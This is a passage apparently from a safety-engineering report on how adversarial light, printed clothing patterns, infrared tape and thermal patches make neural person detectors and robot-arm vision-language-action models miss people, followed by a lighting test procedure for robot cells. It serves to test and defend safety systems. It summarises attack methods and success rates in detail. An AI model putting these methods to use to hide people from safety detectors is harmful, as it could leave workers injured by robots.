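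However, a low average score does not guarantee that a person stays hidden in every pose. Suppose the detection threshold is 0.5 and the attacker tests two lights in ten poses. Light A lowers the score to 0.2 in eight poses but leaves it at 0.8 in the other two, for an average of 0.32. Light B lowers it to 0.45 in all ten. An attacker using the formula would choose light A, although only light B hides the person in every pose. A walking person passes through many poses within the response time, so an attack on a robot cell would have to keep the score below the threshold in nearly every frame. Published success rates for single images do not measure whether an attack can sustain this across frames.

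There are two main ways to search. A gradient-based search calculates how a slight change to each setting would affect the score, then adjusts all the settings together. It can handle an image of 800 by 800 projector pixels, which has 1.92 million colour values. But it needs a model of how the projected light will look to the camera and access to the network's internal calculations.

A query-based search needs only the detector's scores, using the result of each attempt to choose the next light. In the method of Zimmer and colleagues, the computer moves some squares of a coarse pattern at random and keeps the change only if the score falls. In digital tests on the YOLOv8 detector, this hid traffic signs in 98.3 per cent of cases after an average of about 56 queries. Query-based searches work best when there are few settings to adjust, so they tend to use spotlights or coarse squares instead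 of detailed images.

### The families of attack

| Light | Where it falls | Effect on the image | Main obstacle in a robot cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected pattern | Person or background | False edges and colours | Has to stay aligned with a moving person |
| Spotlight | Part or all of the workspace | Changed colour and brightness, new shadows | People can see it |
| Laser spot or beam | Person, background or lens | A small, intense patch, or glare | Small area, and a hazard to eyes |
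| Cast shadow | Person or background | A dark shape with a strong edge | Needs a strong light from one direction |
| Near infrared | Person or background | Bright areas that people cannot see | An infrared filter on the camera blocks most of it |
| Pulsed light | Lens or whole scene | Bright and dark bands | Needs a sensor that reads the image row by row |

Projector attacks go back to at least 2018. Han, Deng and Huang (2026), in *VIPA*, describe an early experiment in which Nichols and Jasper projected a single coloured square and could vary only its position and colour. Later attackers used whole patterns or washes of colour, which people could easily see. In 2022 a method called SPAA made the patterns much fainter by training a neural network to predict how projected light would look to the camera. Each pattern worked best for one camera position and one classifier, a model that gives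 the whole image a label without marking where the object is.

An attacker can make fewer shapes with lasers or shadows than with a projector. According to Zimmer and colleagues, earlier infrared laser attacks could make a model misread a traffic sign but could not make it report a particular wrong sign. That limitation would not protect a worker near a robot, because the attacker only needs the detector to miss the person.

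Pulsed light produces bands through a camera's rolling shutter, as a mains lamp can, but the attacker chooses the timing. *Invisible Perturbations* (2020) treats the recorded image as a mixture of two images, one under room light alone and one under the attacker's lamp alone. For row y, the brightness is

I(y) = I_room(y) + g(y) × I_lamp(y)

where g(y) is the share of that row's exposure during which the lamp was on. If the room contributes 100 units and the lamp 400, a fully lit row records 500 units and an unlit row 100. People may see only steady light.

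Köhler and colleagues aimed a pulsed laser at the lens instead of lighting the scene. They produced bands in the images from seven cameras and then partly simulated the effect on road and surveillance videos. With the most effective settings, the light hid up to 75 per cent of the objects that the detectors had found without it. The attacker did not need to see the camera's images, but without them could not choose which rows the bands would cover.

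Blinding the camera with a bright light produces a large, sudden change that software can easily detect. The bands changed several common measures of image distortion much less, so a robot cell that checks only for overexposed images could keep running during an attack that uses them. However, the bands may drift from frame to frame, as they do under a flickering lamp, and could uncover the person again within the response time.

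### Results from 2025 and 2026

*CAPAA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) extends SPAA to fool three classifiers at once with one projected pattern. It also concentrates the pattern on the parts of the object that most influence the classifiers. In tests with ten objects and seven camera settings, the classifiers mislabelled the object in 82.0 per cent of cases, compared with 64.7 per cent for SPAA.

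The attack was much weaker on four networks that were not used in the search, with success rates from 29.3 per cent on a Swin Transformer to 58.2 per cent on MobileNetV3. SPAA reached between 26.7 and 54.6 per cent on the same networks, so optimising against three classifiers helped only slightly with new ones. An attacker who optimises against a different network from the one in use may therefore lose much of the effect.

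Near-infrared patterns transferred better. A pattern that Zimmer and colleagues optimised to hide signs from YOLOv8 also worked on Faster R-CNN in 93.7 per cent of cases, and one optimised for Faster R-CNN worked on YOLOv8 in 93.4 per cent. These were digital tests on traffic signs, which have standard shapes and colours and vary far less than people do.

They also tested the attack physically, under average room light or daylight of 1,000 lx. From a fixed camera, all ten of their patterns hid the sign, both indoors and in a car park. From a moving car, the detector missed the sign in 79.8 per cent of frames at 10 km/h and 85.7 per cent at 30 km/h. The attack depended on the cameras having no infrared filter. Many colour cameras have one, but cameras that measure depth with infrared light have to let that light through.

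Han, Deng and Huang addressed another weakness of projector attacks, which is that they depend on the camera's position. Their software builds a three-dimensional model of the scene and the projector's light, then optimises one pattern over 18 viewpoints. They tested it on five scenes, each from 20 new viewpoints. Three classifiers gave a wrong label in 74.9 per cent of cases, but attempts to make them give a particular wrong label succeeded in only 32.0 per cent.

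CAPAA's success rate was 56.9 per cent in the same comparison, far below the 82.0 per cent in its original study. The two studies used different objects, viewpoints, classifiers and limits on how visible the patterns could be. A success rate from one experimental setup therefore cannot serve as a general measure of an attack's strength.

In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) test the setup closest to a robot cell, although their models control the arm instead of detecting people. These vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The researchers searched over a spotlight's colour, intensity, height and beam width and found settings that made the models fail. On a real arm, the success rate on a simple pick-and-place task fell from 67.5 to 0 per cent with one model and from 77.5 to 25 per cent with another.

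Each of these percentages comes from 40 trials, so even a result of zero is compatible with a true success rate of up to 8.8 per cent. In simulation, the attacked arm strayed as much as 115.5 cm from its normal path. If one network both controls the arm and detects people, the same light could send the arm into an unexpected area and stop the network from detecting a person standing there, though the study did not test that combination.

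| Study | Light | Target and setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Köhler and colleagues | Pulsed laser at the lens | Object detectors, partly simulated | Up to 75% of detected objects hidden |
| Li, Zhao and colleagues | Projected pattern | Three classifiers, ten still objects | 82.0% wrong labels |
| Zimmer and colleagues | Near-infrared pattern | Detector of traffic signs | All ten patterns worked from a fixed camera; 80 to 86% of frames missed from a moving car |
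| Han, Deng and Huang | Projected pattern | Three classifiers, five still scenes | 74.9% wrong labels |
| Watanabe and colleagues | Spotlight | Two models controlling a real arm | Task success fell to 0% and 25% |

### Why lux limits do not bound these attacks

The brightness of a projector's light on a surface is its output in lumens divided by the area it covers. A projector with 3,000 lumens spread over 2 m², enough to cover a standing person and some of the background, adds

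3,000 / 2 = 1,500 lx

The projector's 1,500 lx equals the upper limit for normal operation in the stereo camera specification. With 300 lx of room light, the total is 1,800 lx, which is above that limit but well below the example cell's limit of 3,000 lx. The cell's limit would therefore allow the projector, even though none of the listed tests uses a pattern chosen to defeat a neural network.

The tests include some patterned light, such as the shadow of a ball, a moving laser dot and light from the projector of an identical device, but these are only a few of the possible patterns. Even a coarse grid of 32 by 32 squares, each either lit or dark, allows about 10³⁰⁸ patterns. Most of them light about half the squares and so have nearly the same average illuminance. Passing a test with uniform light at that level is very little evidence that a device will detect people under those patterns.

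The example envelope also limits the ratio of bright to dark patches to 4:1. This ratio depends on the room light, which also falls on the dark parts of the pattern. The table assumes that the projector's black areas add no light.

| Room light | Ratio with the projector spread over 2 m² | Ratio with the projector spread over 10 m² |
|---|---|---|
| 100 lx | 16:1 | 4:1 |
| 300 lx | 6:1 | 2:1 |
| 1,000 lx | 2.5:1 | 1.3:1 |
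| 3,000 lx | 1.5:1 | 1.1:1 |
| 20,000 lx | 1.08:1 | 1.02:1 |

In 300 lx of room light, an attacker could stay within the 4:1 limit by reducing the projected light to 900 lx. A weak pattern may be enough to cause missed detections. The patterns in *VIPA* changed the scene by an average colour difference of about 1.6 compared with plain grey projector light, on a scale where people begin to notice differences at roughly 1. A contrast limit strict enough to exclude such patterns would also exclude most ordinary shadows.

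Bright room light weakens a projection, but the available measurements cover only a narrow range. Biton and colleagues tested projectors of 1,800, 3,000 and 6,000 lumens against a model car in 100, 200 and 400 lx of room light. The room light made no statistically significant difference, which is unsurprising at these levels because even the weakest projector would add 1,800 lx if it covered 1 m². The result does not show what would happen on a floor in 20,000 lx of sunlight.

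A lux meter also averages over the area of its sensor and over time. One milliwatt of green laser light carries about 0.68 lumens, which produces roughly 35,000 lx in a dot 5 mm wide but adds only 0.34 lx when averaged over 2 m². A lamp that produces 15,000 lx for 1 per cent of the time averages 150 lx, but a row of the camera's sensor exposed during a pulse receives the full brightness. Near infrared adds nothing to a lux reading.

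A lighting envelope therefore needs limits on pattern, timing and wavelength as well as illuminance. These limits cannot exclude every harmful arrangement, so the test programme must include a search for the worst light within them.

### How far the results apply to people near a robot

A wrong label is often a smaller error than a missed detection. The classifiers in the projector studies choose among many labels, some for similar objects, and an attack counts as successful if the model labels an envelope as a file. A person detector misses someone only if it loses every usable candidate detection of that person. The traffic sign tests and the rolling-shutter study measured missed detections, so they are more relevant to person detection than their subjects might suggest.

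Movement makes it much harder to project a pattern onto a person. Han, Deng and Huang report that even a slight movement of the object can misalign the pattern and force them to restart the experiment. In the traffic sign tests, the camera moved but the lamp and the sign stayed still, so the pattern remained on the sign. In a robot cell, a walking person moves about 5 cm relative to a fixed projector between frames. Clothing also folds and stretches, which *VFACamou* (2026) identifies as a particular difficulty for physical attacks on pedestrian detectors. Light aimed at the lens or the background largely avoids these problems.

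Dark work clothes give some protection against projected patterns. When Biton and colleagues projected patterns onto cups that differed only in colour, the detector's confidence fell by 100 per cent for white, light grey and yellow cups but by about 45 per cent for a blue one. Under a 1,500 lx pattern, overalls that reflect 2 per cent of the light return as much light as a surface reflecting 70 per cent would under 43 lx. The pattern keeps its ratio of bright to dark, but the difference in brightness across its edges is much closer to the camera's noise level. However, the same overalls are harder to detect in dim light.

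A fixed camera helps the attacker. In a supplementary test of CAPAA with a teddy bear, the attack succeeded 93.8 per cent of the time from the original camera position but only 48.8 per cent across several positions. An attacker targeting a robot cell could optimise for a single viewpoint and would need to cover only the few paths people take into the cell.

Distance can also make an attack look stronger than it is. In the model car test, the median fall in confidence was 0.65 per cent with the camera at 0.5 m, 15.9 per cent at 1 m and 76.5 per cent at 1.5 m. Beyond 1.5 m the detector could not find the car even without a pattern, so the attack worked best when the detector was already close to missing the car. A person at the far side of a cell, half hidden by a pallet, may be similarly vulnerable.

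Adding a second viewpoint can prevent a missed detection. Biton and colleagues compared the score from one lens of a stereo camera with the higher of the scores from both lenses. Under attack, the model car scored 0.16 with one lens and 0.59 with two, so at a threshold of 0.5 only the pair would have detected it. The lenses of a stereo camera are close together, so cameras on different sides of a cell might help more, provided one light cannot reach both cameras.

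In the example cell, the robot also gets 15 chances to detect a person, because the camera takes 15 frames within the response time. If an attack hid a person in 79.8 per cent of frames, as in the slower traffic sign test, and the misses were independent, the detector would miss all 15 frames in about 3 per cent of entries. If the misses came in long runs, the share could approach 80 per cent. Both figures are far above a target of 10⁻⁷, but they assume that a result for signs applies to people, which none of these studies tested.

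### Accidental light with the same effect

An engineer cannot calculate the hourly rate of deliberate attacks from a detector's test results, because the rate depends on people's decisions. But even very rare attacks would put a cell over its limit. One minute of glare a year put a cell at 42 times its limit, so one hour a year of deliberate glare that hid everyone would put it at about 2,500 times. Preventing access to the light source and the camera is therefore more useful than guessing how often someone will attack.

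Unlike deliberately chosen light, accidental light has sources that an engineer can look for in the cell, estimating how often each one appears. In their simulated spotlight experiment, Watanabe and colleagues also tried random settings. In three sets of tasks, these reduced success from 81.2 to 15.4 per cent, from 89.4 to 7.8 per cent and from 58.4 to 22.4 per cent. The optimised light reduced all three to zero, so random light caused 62 to 91 per cent as much loss. A badly aimed work lamp could have a similar effect on a model trained on images with uniform lighting.

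Flashing emergency lights can also lower detectors' confidence. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) filmed a car through the front camera of a Tesla Model 3, first with emergency lights off and then with them flashing. The confidence of all four detectors stayed above 0.9 until the lights came on, then fluctuated, falling below 0.4 in three of them. The effect occurred mainly in the dark. Feldman and colleagues treat it as both an accidental hazard and something an attacker could exploit.

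Their study followed 16 documented crashes in which Teslas with the autopilot engaged hit parked emergency vehicles. It does not show that the lights caused the crashes, because the researchers had no access to Tesla's detector and investigators have named driver distraction as a primary cause. The experiment also concerned cars rather than people. But many robot cells have a flashing beacon, which may start flashing when something has gone wrong and a worker comes to help.

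Some factories also project assembly instructions onto a workbench, and may dim the room lights to make them easier to read. The projected arrows and text can fall on a worker's sleeves and hands. Nobody has optimised these images to hide a person, but the same few images may appear thousands of times a day. If one of them made the detector miss an arm, the miss would recur at the same step of every assembly.

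## Clothing patterns, patches and small pixel changes

An attacker who cannot control the light can change the surfaces it falls on, or alter the image after the camera records it. Projectors are hard to use on someone walking because the projected pattern must stay aligned with the person. A pattern on clothing avoids this problem because it moves with the wearer.

### Small changes to pixel values

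The earliest adversarial attacks on neural networks added a small number to each pixel value. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision*, give the usual definition. For an image x and a network f, the attacker looks for a change δ such that

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

Here ε is the largest change allowed, and the norm ‖δ‖ₚ is the way of measuring it. Three norms are common:

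- L₀ counts the pixels that change;
- L₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes;
- L∞ is the largest change to any single value.

A change that stays within such a limit is norm-bounded. For an image with values from 0 to 255, a typical L∞ limit is 8. The attacker can then shift each of the 6.2 million colour values in a 1,920 by 1,080 image by up to 8 levels, a change people can hardly see. When the target is a person detector, the attacker has the same aim and uses the same search methods as with adversarial light.

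To make such a change, the attacker has to alter the image data between the sensor and the neural network, for example through the camera's software or the computer that runs the detector. Anyone with this access could more easily replay old images of the robot cell with nobody in it, so the remedy is to protect the data connection.

Resistance to norm-bounded changes is also poor evidence of resistance to changes in lighting. If pixel values are proportional to the light, a lamp that dims by 10 per cent lowers a value of 200 to 180. This change of 20 levels may be harmless, but it is far outside a limit of 8. A detector proven to withstand every change of up to 8 levels could therefore still fail in a shadow.

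### The adversarial T-shirt

A printed pattern needs no access to the data, but folds in the cloth distort it, and it suffers the same losses as projected patterns. The best-known early attempt to overcome the distortion, *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), dates from 2019. The researchers printed a checkerboard on a T-shirt, filmed people walking in it, and tracked the corners of the squares to see how the cloth stretched and folded. They then optimised a pattern over 2,003 video frames while simulating those folds.

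In physical trials the finished shirt hid its wearer from the YOLOv2 detector in 57 per cent of frames. The rate was 64 per cent indoors and 47 per cent outdoors, a difference that Xu and colleagues attribute partly to changing light. A separate pattern made for Faster R-CNN succeeded in 47 per cent of frames. An earlier pattern, designed for a flat piece of cardboard, succeeded in only 18 per cent of frames against YOLOv2 when printed on a shirt. The new shirt worked best when the wearer was within 4 m of the camera and turned no more than 20° away from it, and its success rate fell to 32 per cent when the wearer sat down.

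When researchers tried the 2019 pattern on three newer YOLO versions, the detectors still found 93 to 97 per cent of the people. But that pattern was made for YOLOv2, and an attacker today would optimise a pattern against a newer detector.

### A pattern for elevated cameras

Huang, Ren and colleagues (July 2026) make the same comparison in *AdvSerial*, with a camera position closer to that of a robot cell. They mounted a surveillance camera 3 m above the ground indoors and 5 m outdoors. Their pattern covers about 85 per cent of the body. They optimised it over sequences of eight frames, with a penalty that grows when the detector finds the person again after a run of misses.

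With a detection threshold of 0.5, YOLOv5 missed the person wearing the pattern in 392 of 525 real images, or 74.8 per cent. Its average confidence fell from 84.3 to 39.4 per cent. In a separate set of ten videos, the detector found people in plain clothes in every posture. It found people wearing the pattern in 9 per cent of frames when they stood still, 16 per cent when they ran and 36 per cent when they walked. Huang and colleagues suggest that swinging limbs break up the pattern and expose more of the unaltered body.

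If a walking wearer went undetected in 64 per cent of frames and the misses were independent, the detector would miss all 15 frames available in the example cell in about 0.14 per cent of entries. For someone standing still, it would miss all 15 in 25 per cent of cases. But independence is a poor assumption for a pattern designed to produce unbroken runs of misses. In a simulated street scene with YOLOv2, the longest run of misses in a video was typically about 11 frames and at most 29, nearly twice the number available in the cell.

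Huang and colleagues advise operators to mount cameras at downward angles steeper than 45°. Their simulation supports a steeper minimum, because the pattern succeeded almost every time up to 60° and weakened clearly only near the vertical, where its success rate fell to about 57 per cent between 80° and 90°. A camera 4 m above the floor views a worker's chest at a downward angle steeper than 60° only when the worker is within about 1.6 m of the point directly below it.

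The study is less clear about other detectors. In one comparison, the pattern had a 79 per cent success rate against Faster R-CNN after being optimised on YOLOv2. In another, the transfer rate from any YOLO version to Faster R-CNN was 30 per cent or less. The YOLOv5 result deserves more weight because it is based on real images of a pattern made for that detector.

### How lighting changes a printed pattern

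A printed pattern only reflects light, so its effect depends on the lighting as well as the ink. In even white light, the ratio between its bright and dark areas stays the same at any brightness. Coloured light can make two inks look alike, glare reduces the contrast, and a hard shadow adds an edge the designer did not plan.

Dim light can make a pattern more effective, because the pattern can remain visible after the person's own outline has disappeared into the noise. Suppose the pattern's light areas reflect three times as much as its dark ones, and a pixel on a light area collects 10,000 photons. The difference between light and dark is then about 58 times the combined noise. In light 100 times weaker, it is still about six times the noise. At that level, the 10 per cent difference between the grey overalls and the floor in the earlier example is smaller than the noise.

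Huang and colleagues simulated several kinds of weather, with 3,600 images for each pattern. The table shows the share of people missed when wearing plain clothes and when wearing the pattern made for YOLOv5. The last column adds the effect of the weather on plain clothes to the effect of the pattern on a sunny day.

| Simulated condition | Plain clothes | With pattern | If the two effects simply added up |
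|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny day | 5.6% | 34.6% | – |
| Clear night | 30.6% | 66.7% | 59.6% |
| Fog | 26.4% | 69.4% | 55.4% |
| Hard rain | 6.9% | 27.8% | 36.0% |

The pattern was more harmful at night and in fog than the separate effects would predict, and less harmful in rain. An engineer who tested the pattern only in good light, and tested poor light only with plain clothes, would have underestimated the miss rate in fog by 14 percentage points. A test therefore has to vary clothing and lighting together. The simulation does not give light levels in lux, so its percentages cannot be matched to specific light levels in a cell's lighting envelope.

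### Tape under near-infrared light

Many surveillance cameras switch to near infrared at night and light the scene with LEDs around the lens. *Physics-Based Adversarial Attack on Near-Infrared Human Detector for Nighttime Surveillance Camera Systems* (Niu, Nguyen and colleagues, December 2024) shows why this makes people easier to disguise. At 850 nanometres, most dyed fabrics reflect similar amounts of light, so clothes lose their colours and much of their texture. Retro-reflective tape looks white to the camera, even if it is black to the eye, while electrical insulating tape looks dark.

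The researchers divided a model of the body into 31 parts and made each part black or white. They searched the combinations using only the detector's confidence scores, then stuck the best pattern onto real clothes. A published version of YOLOv5 missed 76.2 per cent of the people it would otherwise have found at 3 m, 91.2 per cent at 4 m and 96.4 per cent at 5 m, an average of 87.9 per cent. The head, hands and feet were easier to see at close range.

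Clothing covered entirely in reflective tape, with no optimised pattern, still caused 31.5 per cent of people to go undetected. This matters in workplaces because people could wear reflective clothing there without intending an attack. The effect depends on the lamp being next to the lens, as it is in many depth cameras that project infrared light.

After Niu and colleagues trained the detector further on infrared video of 13 people, it missed 75.9 per cent of simulated people whose bodies were entirely black, up from 0.7 per cent before. The simulated bodies were flat shapes, much cruder than real clothes, but an integrator who retrains a detector on a few colleagues in similar overalls could create the same weakness.

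### Cold patches and insulation in thermal images

A thermal camera records the heat that people give off, so it works in the dark and may serve as a second channel beside a colour camera. Materials that cool or insulate the body's surface can interfere with its readings.

In *Thermal Topology Collapse*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (March 2026) tested wearable cold patches that stay at about 24 °C for up to ten hours. They searched for one arrangement of curved shapes that would work on many people without further adjustment. In outdoor trials, YOLOv3 missed the wearer in 92.6 per cent of cases. The miss rate was 100 per cent from 4.8 to 6 m and fell to 85.3 per cent at 8.4 m.

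The digital tests covered nine detectors, with a new pattern for each. On one dataset, the attack's success rate ranged from 89.9 per cent against Faster R-CNN to 20.2 per cent against DETR, which uses a transformer, a type of network that relates distant parts of the image to one another. Another transformer detector did nearly as well as DETR on that dataset but missed 72.2 per cent of people on a second one, so using a transformer does not by itself protect a detector from these patterns.

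In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images Based on 3D Modeling* (August 2026), Zhu, Huang and colleagues used insulation instead of cooling. They fixed 36 squares of aerogel, a very light insulating material, inside an ordinary-looking coat. Each square was 6 cm wide and appeared as a dark patch in the thermal image. Volunteers turned on the spot at 3, 5 and 7 m from the camera while the YOLOv9 detector ran with a threshold of 0.7.

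| Clothing | Missed indoors | Missed outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coat | 7.1% | 8.4% |
| Aerogel squares in random positions | 26.5% | 23.0% |
| Aerogel squares in optimised positions | 80.1% | 76.9% |

The random arrangement is the most useful row for judging accidents, because it roughly tripled the miss rate without any search. Above about 30 °C, the squares approach body temperature and the pattern fades. Crossed arms also weakened the pattern's effect, from 81.1 to 60.8 per cent for a standing person. Zhu and colleagues report that fully insulated clothing had only a weak effect in their earlier work, so patchy insulation is probably the greater concern.

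### Ordinary items that could cause a miss

The best evidence of unintentional harm is for high-visibility clothing, although it comes from cars rather than robots. In *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, tested three cars with automatic emergency braking. The cars approached a dummy at 25 mph (40 km/h) in the dark. The Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in all but one run. The table shows the other two cars' average speed reductions with low beams.

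| Car and added light at the crossing | Black clothes | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips on limbs | White clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V, 10 lx | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V, 20 lx | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5, 10 lx | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5, 20 lx | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

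Neither car slowed for the reflective strips. As the light increased, the Mazda braked much harder for black clothes but slightly less for white ones, so a test with black clothes alone would have suggested that more light always helps.

AASHTO Journal's *AAA* reports similarly mixed results from 2025 tests of four cars by AAA, the US motoring organisation. At night, high-visibility clothing improved avoidance in some cases and led to a complete loss of detection in others. Both sets of tests measured whole braking systems. IIHS used at most 20 lx of added light, well below the 100 lx at which the example cell has to stop, so the percentages do not apply to that cell. The results are most clearly a concern for robot cells whose cameras have their own lamps or infrared projectors.

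Reflective strips on clothing can also prevent a sensor from measuring the distance to a person. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) found that a laser scanner often returned no range readings from the strips on a vest, so the software had to locate the wearer from points around them. In a robot cell with a depth sensor, a reflective vest could therefore cause the same loss of distance readings as strong sunlight.

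Patterned workwear seems less likely to make a detector using a colour camera miss a person. Huang and colleagues also tested garments with no optimised pattern. YOLOv2 missed fewer people in random coloured noise (14.3 per cent) than in plain white (17.0 per cent), and Faster R-CNN missed only slightly more (6.3 against 5.5 per cent). The study did not test checks, camouflage or large logos, which have more structure than noise.

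A carried panel interferes with detection mainly by hiding the body. *VISLIX* (2025) identifies occlusion as the main reason for missed people in its examples. This fits the effect of hidden legs in the street images that Khoshkdahan and colleagues analysed. A glossy or foil-covered panel could also add a moving reflection. In a thermal image, a cooling vest or a tool belt over a warm jacket could produce patches like the random aerogel squares.

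None of these experiments tested vests, panels or cooling garments near an industrial robot. The closest result is the helmet test by Duque Suárez and colleagues. Such items are far more common than attackers. If one entry in ten is by someone in a reflective vest, a detector that never misses anyone else can miss at most one vest wearer in a million to meet a target of 10⁻⁷ misses per entry.

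## Running the lighting tests

A lighting test measures how often the system fails to report people in time under chosen lighting conditions. The procedure below adapts the Bureau of Indian Standards' stereo camera specification to a neural detector in the example cell, using people instead of test pieces. Steps without a named source are ordinary engineering practice, and example figures without one are illustrative.

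### Fixing the system and dividing the envelope

The engineer first freezes everything that affects the result: the trained network, the confidence threshold, any tracker or confirmation rule, the camera and its settings, and the computer that runs the software. A checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, identifies the exact network. If the installed camera adjusts its exposure automatically, it must also do so during the test, within the same limits.

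The engineer then divides the lighting envelope into test conditions. Each of its seven properties could have four levels, all within the limits for normal operation:

| Property | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illuminance on the person | 100 lx | 300 lx | 1,000 lx | 3,000 lx |
| Direction of the main light | overhead | from behind the camera | from the side | 30° from the line of sight |
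| Contrast, set by clothing | overalls reflecting 2% | overalls matching the floor | white overalls | dark overalls, white helmet |
| Colour | 2,700 K | 4,000 K | 6,500 K | 4,000 K with 10% red light |
| Flicker | none | 30% at 100 Hz | LED pulses at 1,000 Hz | welding flashes |
| Change during the entry | none | doubles in 0.1 s | rises tenfold in 5 s | falls tenfold in 5 s |
| Pattern | even | 2:1 shadow edge | 4:1 stripes | 4:1 patch moving at 1 m/s |

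Light outside the limits needs separate tests with a different pass criterion. Below 100 lx, for example, the robot in this cell has to stop whether or not anyone is there. Reflective vests also need separate tests if the camera has its own lamp.

### People, clothing and paths

The test group should vary in height, build and skin tone, and wear the clothes people wear in the cell. The tests should also include the three groups of dangerous situations that Kurzidem and colleagues identified for their detector: people who are partly hidden, for instance by a box they are carrying; people in unusual postures, such as bending down to tie a shoe; and people wearing something unexpected, such as a fire protection suit.

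Kurzidem and colleagues also limit walking speed to 1.6 m/s, arm and leg speed to 2 m/s, and acceleration to 2 m/s². At these limits, someone who steps out from behind a pallet can reach full walking speed in 0.8 seconds. The paths should include such starts, slow entries, and stops inside the zone.

The stereo specification places its test pieces near the background, near the camera's end of the detection zone and near the outer border, because detection may fail at only one of these places. People should pass through the same places and through the corners of the image. Some runs need several people at once, since the specification lists the number of objects as one factor that can lengthen the response time.

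The detector under test cannot protect the people taking part, so either the arm stays switched off or a certified laser scanner guards it. Some recordings need a moving arm because its shadow and reflections are part of the scene.

### Setting and measuring the light

The engineer lets the lamps warm up, then sets each condition and measures the illuminance in two places. One reading is at chest height, on the side of the person facing the camera. The other is at the lens, with the meter perpendicular to the camera's line of sight, as in the stereo specification.

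The engineer measures the light at chest height at several points along each path, because light from a small lamp falls with the square of the distance. A lamp that gives 1,000 lx at 2 m gives 250 lx at 4 m. The engineer repeats the readings at the end of the session to check for drift.

A lux meter averages out flicker, so the engineer needs a light sensor that takes several thousand readings a second to record it. The engineer also needs to measure infrared light when testing depth cameras that use it.

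The engineer should test the lighting conditions in random order. If the tests always went from bright to dim light, a camera that became noisier as it warmed up would make the model seem worse in dim light than it is.

### Recording and scoring whole entries

Each recording starts before the person reaches the detection zone and ends after they have left. A light barrier at the border of the zone can record when they enter without relying on the detector. A 10-millisecond error in the entry time corresponds to 16 mm of walking.

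The log should record the exposure, gain and time of every frame, every candidate detection with its confidence score (including those below the threshold), and the stop signal. It should also identify the person, clothing, path and lighting condition. Each lighting condition needs some recordings with nobody in the cell, because otherwise a detector that always reported a person would pass every test.

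The engineer scores an entry as a miss if the system does not send a stop signal within the allowed 0.5 seconds after the person crosses the border. The share of missed frames can be a poor predictor of missed entries. In the following invented visits, each person stays for five seconds, or 150 frames, and one detection is enough to stop the robot.

| What the detector does | Frames missed | Result |
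|---|---|---|
| Misses every second frame | 50% | Reported in time |
| Misses the first 15 frames and no others | 10% | Missed entry |
| Reports the person at once, then loses them for 30 frames | 20% | Reported in time, but the robot may restart |

Kurzidem and colleagues scored 2,520 individual frames, in which the detector missed 1,897 of 7,532 labelled people, or 25.2 per cent. They calculated that combining nine frames would meet PL b, which allows at most 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, because 0.2518⁹ is about 4 × 10⁻⁶. As they point out, this holds only if the frames are independent. Nine frames last 0.3 seconds at 30 frames per second, and a person tying a shoe stays bent for much longer.

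Their calculation also compares a probability per group of frames with a limit per hour. At ten entries an hour, nine independent frames would give 4 × 10⁻⁵ misses per hour, which is four times the limit. Meeting the limit would take eleven frames. Scoring whole entries avoids assuming that frames are independent, because the result already includes any run of misses.

The stereo specification adds an endurance test in which the device runs for 96 hours with a test piece in the zone. No person can stand there that long, so testing a person detector this way would require a mannequin that the engineer has shown the detector recognises. The long run can reveal faults that a short test would miss, such as an overheating computer or a camera that keeps sending the same image.

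### Choosing the combinations

Seven properties at four levels give 4⁷, or 16,384, combinations. Some are impossible within the envelope. For example, a tenfold rise ending at 100 lx would have to start at 10 lx, below the lower limit. Removing such cases leaves 11,264 combinations, assuming the table gives the illuminance at the end of the change.

Engineers can test far fewer conditions if they only require each pair of levels from two different properties to occur together at least once. There are 21 pairs of properties with 16 combinations of levels each, which makes 336 combinations. One test condition covers 21 of them, so at least 16 conditions are necessary. Some combinations end up being tested more than once, so plans generated by software typically have about two dozen conditions. Covering every combination of levels for any three properties takes at least 64 conditions, and about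 100 in practice.

The times below assume two minutes per entry and 20 entries per condition, except that the search uses 200 single entries.

| Method | Conditions | Time | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full grid | 16,384 | 10,900 hours | Small envelopes | Cost |
| Every three levels together | about 100 | 67 hours | Critical properties | Misses effects of four or more |
| Every two levels together | about 24 | 16 hours | A first broad test | Misses many effects of three |
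| Random, by expected use | any number | depends on the target | Estimating the miss rate in use | Few trials in rare light |
| Worst-case search | 200 | 7 hours | Finding failures | Gives no miss rate |

The full grid would take about five and a half years at 2,000 working hours a year. Testing pairs is a reasonable start because several of the known failures involve two factors, such as weak light with a cluttered background. But 24 conditions can cover at most 24 of the 64 combinations of any three properties, so they could easily miss a case such as dim light on grey overalls with striped shadows.

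The engineer also has to rotate people, postures and paths through the conditions. If the tallest person always appeared in the brightest light, nobody could tell whether height or light had helped the detector.

**Random sampling by expected use** starts with a log of when people enter the cell and the lighting at the time. The engineer then draws test conditions in the same proportions as the log. This directly estimates the miss rate in use, but if low sun accounts for 1 per cent of entries, a sample of 1,000 contains only about ten low-sun cases.

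A common remedy is to test rare light more often and correct for it afterwards:

m = Σ wᵢ × mᵢ

Here wᵢ is the share of real entries that occur in condition i, and mᵢ is the miss probability measured in that condition. If the miss probability is 0.1 per cent for 99 per cent of entries and 20 per cent for the remaining 1 per cent, which occur in low sun, the total is about 0.3 per cent, and two thirds of the misses occur in low sun. The correction depends on accurate shares, so it can be wrong if a dark winter or a new shift changes them.

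The test set of Kurzidem and colleagues shows why the weights matter. They looked for scenes in which detectors fail and added more of them. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but the resulting 25.2 per cent does not estimate how often their detector would miss a frame in normal use.

### Searching for the worst light

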